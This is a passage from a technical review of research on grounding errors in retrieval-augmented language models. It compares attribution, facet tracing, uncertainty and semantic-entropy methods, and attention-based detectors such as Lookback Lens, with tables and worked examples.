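| Remove the look-alikes | Error stays | Error stays | Error stays | Error goes |
| Write the sentence first instead of last | Error stays | Error goes | Error stays | Error stays |
| Reward abstaining | Error mostly stays | Error mostly stays | Error goes | Error goes only if the model was unsure |

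A model that fills a gap often draws on memory, so removing the source does not distinguish gap-filling from an override. Telling them apart requires checking whether the source contained the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) avoids the problem with "canary" questions, whose answers are verifiably absent from the documents, so any answer must lack support. Moving a sentence to the front also removes any mistakes that came before it, so an error that disappears may have come from snowballing rather than from the sentence's position. Correcting the earlier text while leaving the sentence at the end would distinguish these two causes.

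### The ultrasound error again

The ultrasound answer matched its source until the model added "for the best pictures" to the range of 20 to 32 weeks. If the model had not planned the whole phrase in advance, an explanation has to account for its choice of the word "best".

The error could have come from memory, since the remembered range that Sun and colleagues report for the best pictures, 24 to 32 weeks, ends with the same number. It could also have come from the passage, which describes 3D ultrasounds as "best performed between 20 and 32 weeks" and so puts "best" right next to the wrong range.

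One could test this by giving the model the passage and its own answer up to "pregnancy", then measuring the probability of "for the best pictures". If the probability drops sharply when "best performed" or the statement about 24 to 30 weeks is removed from the passage, the model probably mixed up two parts of the passage. If it stays high without the passage, memory or ordinary phrasing is enough to explain the error. Another test would delete only the range of 20 to 32 weeks and have the model write the sentence again. Writing "24 to 30" would suggest that the original error was a mix-up, while writing "24 to 32" would suggest that it came from memory.

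Putting the sentence first would show whether length played a part. Rewarding abstention should make little difference because the passage answers the question, though it could help if the model was unsure which range went with which claim. Sun and colleagues use the case only as an illustration, so its cause remains unknown. But the source must have had some influence, since the remembered range starts at 24, not 20.

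### Removing one sentence at a time

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, automate the removal test. Their method, ARC-JSD, keeps the model's answer fixed and deletes one sentence of the source at a time. After each deletion, it compares the model's probabilities at every token of the answer with the original ones:

score of a sentence = Σ JSD(*P* with the full source, *P* without that sentence)

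The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence described in the discussion of ReDeEP. The sentence with the highest score influenced the answer most. For example, when Qwen2-7B had to give the birth date of a singer in the pop group Ratata, the sentence containing that date scored 18.64, and the next highest scored 0.24.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On average, ARC-JSD identified the sentence containing the evidence about 11% more accurately than earlier methods. The researchers suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below about 0.02 bits, because the model then either answered from memory or had only irrelevant passages.

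A high score shows that a sentence affected the answer, but not that the model understood it. The method can also miss a fact that appears in two sentences, since deleting either one leaves the other. In its present form, it could not settle the ultrasound case because both ranges are in the same sentence, but Li and colleagues say it could be extended to phrases.

They also looked for the parts of the model that respond most to the key sentence. These included middle and later feed-forward layers, which is another reason not to equate activity in those layers with memory. In Qwen2-7B, they then weakened the five most responsive attention heads and feed-forward layers whenever these pushed the prediction away from the word the model went on to write. The share of answers that contradicted the correct information in the key sentence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random parts reduced it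 only to 12.7%.

Missing information cannot explain these errors, because the answer was in a sentence that had influenced the model. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models often attend to the right passage and then lose the information. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the experimenters say they chose 200 questions the model had failed to answer truthfully, yet the unaltered model had an F1 of 76.1 in this experiment.

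### Splitting questions into facets

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compares causes most directly. It splits 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 facets and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into 24,039. Facets are smaller questions that one can answer separately. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. Its facets are who played for Oklahoma and whether Billy Vessels won the trophy.

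A search program retrieved five passages for each facet. The researchers put the results into a matrix, with a row for each facet and a column for each passage. Each cell records how similar the passage is to the facet and how well it supports the model's answer:

support = probability that the passage implies the answer − probability that it contradicts the answer

A separate language model estimates the two probabilities, so support runs from −1 to 1.

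Three models then answered every facet in three ways. In strict mode, they could use only the passages and had to reply "NO_ANSWER" if these were not enough. In soft mode, they could combine the passages with their own knowledge. In memory-only mode, they had no passages. The pattern of successes and failures gave each facet one of five labels:

- *Failure* means that retrieval found nothing relevant and the model gave no answer in strict mode.
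- *Misaligned* means that the passages were on topic but contradicted the answer or did not support it.
- *Overridden* means that strict mode failed despite relevant passages, while soft or memory-only mode succeeded.
- *Helpful* means that memory-only mode failed and strict mode succeeded.
- *Robust* means that all three modes succeeded.

| Questions and model | Failure | Misaligned | Overridden | Helpful | Robust |
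|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% | 22.3% | 12.5% | 9.6% | 35.1% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 0.2% | 34.4% | 51.6% | 13.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 38.2% | 53.1% | 8.3% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.7% | 0.7% | 32.1% | 34.5% | 18.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 0.7% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 15.6% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 2.7% | 47.1% | 41.0% | 7.2% |

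Overall, Elchafei and colleagues found that models overrode the evidence for 28.4% of facets in the medical questions and 42.3% in HotpotQA, while retrieval failed for 7.0% and 5.8%. They conclude that models ignore evidence far more often than retrieval fails to find it.

I don't think the labels can bear that conclusion.

The percentages are shares of all facets, not of errors, and a facet counts as overridden only if the model got it right in at least one mode. In the Sugar Bowl example, the model correctly named Billy Vessels with the help of memory. The passages were on topic but apparently did not contain the answer, and they gave it almost no support (0.00 for one facet and 0.10 for the other). The study labels this an override, but the model was filling a gap in the passages with a claim that happened to be true.

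Other results suggest that the label mixes different causes. The passages strongly supported some "overridden" medical answers and strongly contradicted others. On the same medical facets, the share of failures was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini, although it should depend mainly on the passages. The labels therefore seem to depend partly on how readily each model declines to answer.

Passages can also lead a model to replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. Asked for the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory but "Bosnian" when it also had the passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that false passages made GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 abandon more than half of the answers they had got right from memory.

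### Taking memory away

Researchers can also make the model's memory useless instead of removing the source. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text, replacing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the structure and the reasoning each question required.

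All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the real-world fact. Familiar material seems to help a model work through a text, and the mistakes it makes without that help rarely come from remembered answers.

This is good evidence against memory as a general explanation of errors, but weaker evidence about direct conflicts, because an invented name is unlikely to prompt the model to recall the original fact. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. Mixing familiar names with altered facts therefore caused extra errors, as the memory explanation predicts.

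Each text also came with questions that could not be answered from it. If models filled such gaps mainly with memorized facts about the subject, they should have declined to answer more often when the subject was fictitious. They did not do so consistently. On the unanswerable reasoning questions, two models declined significantly more often and one significantly less often.

Even when the source is false, many errors match neither the source nor the model's memory. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models repeated a planted false answer in 59.6% of the cases they answered, gave the true answer from memory in 4.3%, and gave some other wrong answer in the remaining 36.2%.

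### What overlooked errors look like

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined RAGTruth's labels and sorted 3,540 newly marked errors by type:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% |
| Inconsistent numbers or logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% |
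| Other | 10.3% |

The original annotators missed these errors, so they are probably subtler than most. The labels describe what an error looks like, which is weak evidence of its cause. Still, more than half of the errors are generalisations and inferences that go beyond the source, which fits the view that models add to what the source gives them. Only about one in twelve appears to come from the model's memory.

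"Memory" can include habits as well as remembered facts. In one case, a source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the model wrote "John Doe", the usual placeholder name. In a similar case from Sun and colleagues, a model changed a per mille sign (‰) to a percent sign. Both times, the model replaced an unusual form with a common one. *MemoReason*'s count of repeated facts would not capture such a habit.

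### How the causes combine

When a model lacks facts it needs, it may fill the gap from memory, so missing facts and reliance on memory may both contribute to the same error. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested whether models make confident errors on multi-step questions because they lack intermediate facts or because they cannot reason. Supplying one of the facts temporarily increased confident fabrication, apparently because the model built the remaining steps on it from memory. With three facts supplied, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance.

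Dilution could also make the model rely more on memory. As the source's influence shrinks, the model's predictions should move towards those it would make without a source. AdaCAD's failure to improve the ends of long summaries does not rule this out, because contrastive methods can only amplify a difference that still exists. In the earlier invented example, CAD raised the probability of "30" from 0.45 to 0.73. If the source's influence had shrunk so much that it raised the probability only from 0.20 to 0.22, CAD would raise it only to 0.24. A better test would compare the predictions with and without the source at several points in a long answer. If dilution makes the model rely more on memory, the two sets of predictions should converge, and late errors should resemble what the model writes without the source.

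The balance between causes also varies with the task. Sun and colleagues report results for the chunk version of ReDeEP on Llama3-8B. Its source score predicted errors better than its memory score on RAGTruth (AUROC 0.69 against 0.61) but worse on Dolly (0.62 against 0.73).

### From small models to large ones

Most evidence about what happens inside a model comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Findings about particular parts of these models may not apply to larger models, since the link between errors and copying heads was not found even in a small Qwen model. Li and colleagues found that ARC-JSD still outperformed other methods on a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, but that shows only that the method can find influential sentences in that model.

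Findings about behaviour carry over better. In *MemoReason*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern as models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was the most accurate of the nine models, but its overall error rate rose from 4.3% on the real texts to 7.7% on the fictitious ones, the largest relative increase. Only 2.0% of its wrong answers to the reasoning questions repeated the real fact. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the difference between real and fictitious texts persisted at all three reasoning-effort settings.

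The proportions of different errors are unlikely to be the same in larger models. A larger model has more stored knowledge that could conflict with a source, but it is also more likely to be right when it adds information the source doesn't contain. Larger models could therefore make fewer false claims without being any better grounded in the source.

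## Detecting errors from the model's uncertainty

One family of methods detects errors without identifying their cause, using only the model's uncertainty about what it wrote. The idea is that when a model makes something up, it usually assigns similar probabilities to several continuations.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will put most of its probability on "footballer", because its training text mentioned him often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be false. If each prompt were run ten times, the model would probably call Messi a footballer every time but might give John Smith several different jobs.

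The same reasoning should apply to answers written from a source. If a model has found the right range of weeks in a passage on ultrasounds, it should assign that range a much higher probability than any other. But researchers developed most of these methods on questions without source documents, so the early results concern answers from memory.

### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest methods use probabilities that the model calculates anyway. For a sentence of *J* tokens, where *p* is the probability of each token the model wrote:

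average surprisal = −(1/*J*) Σ ln *p*

Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written instead. At each position, the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the earlier ultrasound example, the invented probabilities were 0.45 for "30" and 0.55 for "32". Their entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two options. If one option had a probability of 0.99, the entropy would be 0.06 nats.

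A detector can average these values over a sentence or use the highest one. The highest value may be more useful for detecting grounding errors, because a single wrong number is often surrounded by words that are easy to predict.

Manakul and colleagues tested both versions on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. People judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores the base rate, here 73.0 out of 100. Average surprisal scored 83.2, and the surprisal of the least probable token in each sentence scored 87.5. Entropy did slightly worse, perhaps because OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens.

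If a service doesn't return probabilities, one can run the finished text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but this works badly. With LLaMA-30B as the substitute, average surprisal scored 75.4, barely better than guessing. Models phrase things differently, so a word that is likely under one model may be improbable under another.

Uncertainty about phrasing can make entropy a misleading sign of error, even when the probabilities come from the right model. If "scan" and "appointment" are equally probable in a sentence about booking an ultrasound, the entropy is as high as when two dates are equally probable, although only the uncertainty about dates suggests an error.

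### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT compares complete answers, so it doesn't need probabilities. It sends the model the same question 20 more times, with more randomness in the choice of words, and checks each sentence of the original answer against the 20 new answers. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare them. The best method prompts a language model to judge whether each new answer supports the sentence, then averages the results, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 15 of the 20 answers do not support the sentence, it scores 0.75.

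This version scored 93.4 on the GPT-3 passages. A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions scored 92.5 with less computation. The simplest version, which looks for the word in each sentence that appears least often in the samples, scored 85.6. Fewer samples may be enough, since the correlation between the best version's scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. Spataru and colleagues also used SelfCheckGPT for the compute-intensive stopping rule in their experiments on drift.

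In another experiment, the researchers compared GPT-3's sentences with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of with its other answers. With the same language model making the comparison, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On the harder task of finding major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, the score rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Manakul and colleagues point out that no database could cover every possible use of a language model. This is the main reason for relying on the model's other answers, but it doesn't apply to RAG, where a relevant text is already in the prompt.

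### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy combines the idea of sampling with the mathematics of entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, calculate it in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A second model sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
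3. The software calculates the entropy of the clusters, ignoring differences of wording within them.

For a set of clusters *c*, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

*P*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in cluster *c*, rescaled so that the probabilities of all clusters add up to 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster works about as well.

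Suppose that a model answers the ultrasound question ten times. Six answers give 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures, three give 20 to 32, and one gives 24 to 32. The clusters contribute as follows:

- Six answers: −0.6 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.31
- Three answers: −0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.36
- One answer: −0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.23

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

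Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models from three families, on questions including trivia, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities of whole answers without clustering, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

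Longer texts need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers first split each text into single claims. They had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy of the answers. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

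The clustering can go wrong too. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a digital television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate clusters and wrongly reported uncertainty. A newer variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), replaces the entailment check with distances between embeddings. That avoids many calls to a second model, but two answers that differ in one number may have very similar embeddings.

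### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) eliminate almost all of the extra computation by training a small classifier, or probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

To train the probe, they ran a model on a set of questions, recorded its internal state and calculated semantic entropy from ten samples in the usual way. The probe learned to tell high entropy from low using the internal state. Unlike probes trained on labels for truth or grounding, it needed no information about which answers were correct. It uses the state from a single pass, either at the end of the answer or just before the model starts to write. Using the state before the model writes could allow a system to decline a question without generating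 anything.

The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. They detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness did on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, they did 8 to 11 points better for short answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from the model's activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world. The probes were still less accurate than sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025) combines semantic entropy probes with the source and memory scores of the ReDeEP detector.

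### Errors that the model repeats

All these methods have trouble detecting errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose the model misreads the passage the same way every time, so all ten answers to the ultrasound question give 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. The answers form one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0. A probe that predicted the entropy perfectly would give the same result in both cases.

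Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors learned from bad training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's main answer. Then they tested detectors separately on these errors and on the ones that varied, using four models and two sets of questions without sources. The ranges below are AUROC values:

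| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the first group because the researchers selected those errors for their consistency. It can even do worse than guessing, since some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows show that every detector, including those that do not compare samples, did worse on self-consistent errors.

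Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The exact numbers depend on the sampling. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, which makes word choice less random than the temperature of 1 in the *Nature* study, so more errors would have looked consistent.

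A second model can help detect errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations improved detection of self-consistent errors in all four models.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) suggests that training a base model to be an assistant worsens the problem by making its answers more uniform. For 40% of the questions in its main test, all ten samples fell into one cluster. On those questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, while token entropy reached 0.603. A model can therefore be slightly unsure about individual tokens even when its answers all agree, but the signal is weak. The 40% figure comes from clustering answers by shared words. Clustering by embeddings raised it to 79%, so the result depends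 heavily on how answers are compared.

### Which errors uncertainty detectors find

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask which kinds of wrong answer existing detectors respond to. They argue that "hallucination" should mean a wrong answer given confidently. They audited 91 papers with that word in the title, and only 35% defined it this way.

They sort wrong answers with a re-elicitation test, which asks the same question in other ways to see whether any version brings out the right answer. The full test used 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for the randomness of word choice, none of which added hints. Each wrong answer gets one of three labels:

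- A *semantic illusion* is an error for which at least one version brings out the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that no version does, but the model says at least once that it does not know or is unsure.
- A *confabulation* is an error for which the model gives a confident wrong answer every time.

The last term is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that vary. "Persistent error" is a clearer name for what Kim and colleagues mean. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, though a longer search could still change a label from persistent error to semantic illusion.

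The researchers then evaluated 14 detection and correction methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions were short factual ones from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without any sources. Seven of the methods use uncertainty, among them SelfCheckGPT. The researchers assigned the labels twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer and then with an additional instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The methods saw only the original question. These are the averages for the seven uncertainty methods, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion:

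| Label | Share of errors, no invitation | Score | Missed | Share of errors, with invitation | Score | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

In both cases, the detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a model that admits its ignorance has not misled anyone. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" turned most persistent errors into expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the remaining errors, which the model asserted despite having that option.

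The 50.4% miss rate for persistent errors is an average over methods that differ widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, and it concerns only 4% of the errors. Multiplying the shares by the miss rates suggests that missed persistent errors make up about 2% of all errors, while missed semantic illusions make up about 23%. Semantic illusions are therefore the larger problem for someone who wants to catch as many errors as possible.

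A high score for expressed uncertainty is not always a failure either. The label applies if the model expresses uncertainty under even one of the many versions of the question, so its answer to the original question may still have been a confident mistake that a user would want the detector to flag.

Methods that use the model's statements about its own confidence were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Methods that use internal activations were better at finding persistent errors than semantic illusions. With the invitation, the uncertainty methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% of the persistent errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

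These results may not carry over to grounding errors. When a model answers without a source, a persistent error probably means it lacks the fact or cannot recall it. Kim and colleagues recommend supplying the missing knowledge in such cases, but when a model persistently misreads a document, the prompt already contains the knowledge it needs.

### What happens when a source is present

The *Nature* study left out the passages that came with some of its questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Kossen and colleagues put them back in one experiment. When Llama-2-7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, so its greater certainty was justified. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without passages.

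Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that uncertainty also falls when the document is useless. They tested seven measures on three sets of questions. These are the average values of semantic entropy on one of them, PopQA:

| Document in the prompt | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 |
| Irrelevant | 4.37 | 3.73 |
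| Found by keyword search | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Relevant | 3.19 | 3.26 |

Their formula differs from the one above, so the values should be compared only within the table. For Mistral-7B, an irrelevant document lowered uncertainty about four-fifths as much as a relevant one did. For Llama2-7B, uncertainty rose slightly when the irrelevant document left the answer unchanged. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer, apparently to one the model gave more consistently.

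Retrieval does not always improve answers, so the certainty it adds can do harm. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark that scores both accuracy and uncertainty, Llama-3.1-8B solved 88% of the problems in one coding test without retrieval and at most 86% with it. One retrieval method lowered its accuracy on seven of eight tests.

Soudani and colleagues also describe how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives an accurate document. Suppose the question is where Manchester United play, and the document gives the correct answer, Old Trafford. If the model answers "Old Trafford" both with and without the document, its uncertainty should fall when it has the document. If it answers "Wembley" both times, its uncertainty should rise. Uncertainty should also fall when the document changes a wrong answer to a right one, rise when the answer changes from right to wrong, and stay about the same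 when an irrelevant document leaves the answer unchanged.

Uncertainty usually fell, as it should, when the answer with the document was right, but it also tended to fall when that answer was wrong. With documents from keyword search, for example, Llama2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55 on questions where it gave the same wrong answer with and without the document. If the document was accurate and relevant, such an answer is a grounding error, and adding the document made it harder to detect. However, the researchers identified these cases by comparing the model's answers with the official ones, so some of the retrieved documents may not have contained the right answer.

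More recent figures come from Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs many detectors under the same conditions. Qwen3-4B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set in which some passages do not contain the answer. These are the AUROC values for detecting answers that the passage did not support:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RAUQ, which combines uncertainty with attention | 0.59 |
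| Focus, a refined measure of token uncertainty | 0.64 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 |
| The best uncertainty measures combined | 0.69 |
| Best probe trained on labelled answers | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, without training | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, after training | 0.87 |

The simplest uncertainty measure beat the two elaborate ones, and combining the measures added little. None of the measures needs labelled examples, but GPT-5.4-mini does not need them either. The measures were also poor at detecting whether a passage contained the answer, with AUROC values between 0.52 and 0.59. These results come from only one small model, which gave short answers. Parchiev and colleagues did not report uncertainty measures for RAGTruth, because the internal signals of the models that wrote those answers are no longer available and another model's uncertainty is a poor substitute.

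### Correcting uncertainty for the source

Soudani and colleagues tried to repair the measures by answering each question with and without the source and then adjusting the uncertainty:

corrected uncertainty = (*k*₄ − *k*₁*E* − *k*₂*R*₁ − *k*₃*R*₂) × uncertainty

*E* measures whether the two answers agree. *R*₁ measures whether the source supports the answer the model gave without the source, and *R*₂ measures whether the source supports the answer the model gave with it. All three range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights *k* using separate questions.

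They tried three ways of measuring support. One uses the answering model itself. It compares the model's probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the source, and counts the tokens for which they differ substantially. The second uses a general entailment model, and the third uses MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against documents. For Llama2-7B, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with these AUROC values:

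| Version | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Corrected with the model's own probabilities | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Corrected with the entailment model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Corrected with MiniCheck | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The gains over semantic entropy came from a separate model that compared the answer with the source. Comparing the generating model's probabilities with and without the source gave no improvement. The weights for MiniCheck are consistent with this, with 0.90 on whether the source supports the final answer and 0.05 on each of the other two terms. When the two answers agree, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.20 if the source fully supports them and by 1.15 if it does not support them at all.

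Multiplying the uncertainty by a correction factor has no effect when the uncertainty is zero, so the simple version of semantic entropy would still be 0 in the ultrasound example with ten identical misreadings. Soudani and colleagues' version also reflects how improbable each answer is, so it averaged about 3 even with a relevant document. Adding a penalty for lack of support, instead of multiplying, would avoid the problem.

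*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) estimates how useful each retrieved passage is to the model answering the question. Low estimates for all the passages suggest that the answer will be wrong. This could detect when a search found nothing helpful, but it is less suited to the ultrasound error, where the passage was useful and the model misread it.

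## Detecting errors from the model's internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers it calculates to produce each token, might reveal confident errors that its uncertainty cannot. Unlike a word's probability alone, they could show whether a passage influenced the word. For example, if a model gives the same wrong range of weeks every time, its activations may still show whether it took the range from the right sentence.

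A probe also adds almost no computation to a single pass, because the model calculates the activations anyway. The probe can flag a word before the model finishes the sentence. Semantic entropy probes already work this way, but they only predict uncertainty. Other probes test for signs that the answer departs from its source.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's internal activity contains signs of unsupported text. They had Llama-2-13B summarize news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked the unsupported words, and the researchers trained probes to find them from the model's internal activity. When judging whether a whole answer contained an error, the best probes reached an F1 of 75% on summaries, 94% on conversations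 and 90% on restaurants. An expert annotator scored 55%, 89% and 79%. Errors were so common in the last two tasks that flagging answers at random, at the rate that maximized F1, would have scored 79% on conversations and 71% on restaurants.

Unsupported additions were easier to detect than contradictions at every layer. The probes also did poorly on tasks they had not been trained for, perhaps because each had learned patterns specific to one dataset. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that there may be no consistent signal across tasks.

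### Lookback Lens

Attention offers the most direct evidence of where a model is getting its information. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention that each head gives to the source with the attention it gives to the answer so far:

lookback ratio = average weight per source token / (average weight per source token + average weight per written token)

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a 1,000-token source and 20% to the 100 tokens already written. Each source token receives 0.0008 on average and each written token 0.0020, so the ratio is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0020), or about 0.29. Because the formula uses averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5 however long the answer gets. A low ratio therefore suggests more than the effect of a longer answer.

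Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios for each token. Lookback Lens averages them over a stretch of text and feeds them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability. Chuang and colleagues trained it on the model's answers to questions and its summaries of news articles, in which GPT-4o had marked the errors. They compared it with a classifier that used the hidden states of the model's 28th layer, meaning the residual stream at that point. These are the AUROC values:

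| Detector and training task | Marked stretches, same task | Marked stretches, other task | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

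The scores in the "marked stretches" columns overstate how well both detectors would work in a live system, because the detectors were given the start and end of each suspicious passage from the labels. A live system has to slide a window along the text instead. With a sliding window, Lookback Lens transferred to a new task better than the hidden-state classifier did, but its score of 0.66 is too low to be of much use.

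The detector also transferred partly to a larger model, Llama-2-13B. The researchers first had to map that model's 1,600 heads onto the smaller model's 1,024. On marked stretches, the transferred detector's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for a detector trained on the larger model itself.

A high lookback ratio, meaning more attention to the source, predicted sound text in some heads but errors in others. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries reached an AUROC of 0.85 using all the heads, 0.75 using the 100 whose high ratios most strongly predicted sound text, and 0.74 using the 100 whose high ratios most strongly predicted errors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads that predict errors when their ratio is high keep the answer consistent with itself. Lookback ratios are still used as detector features, and *LEMON* (2026) describes them in its work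 on monitoring new models.

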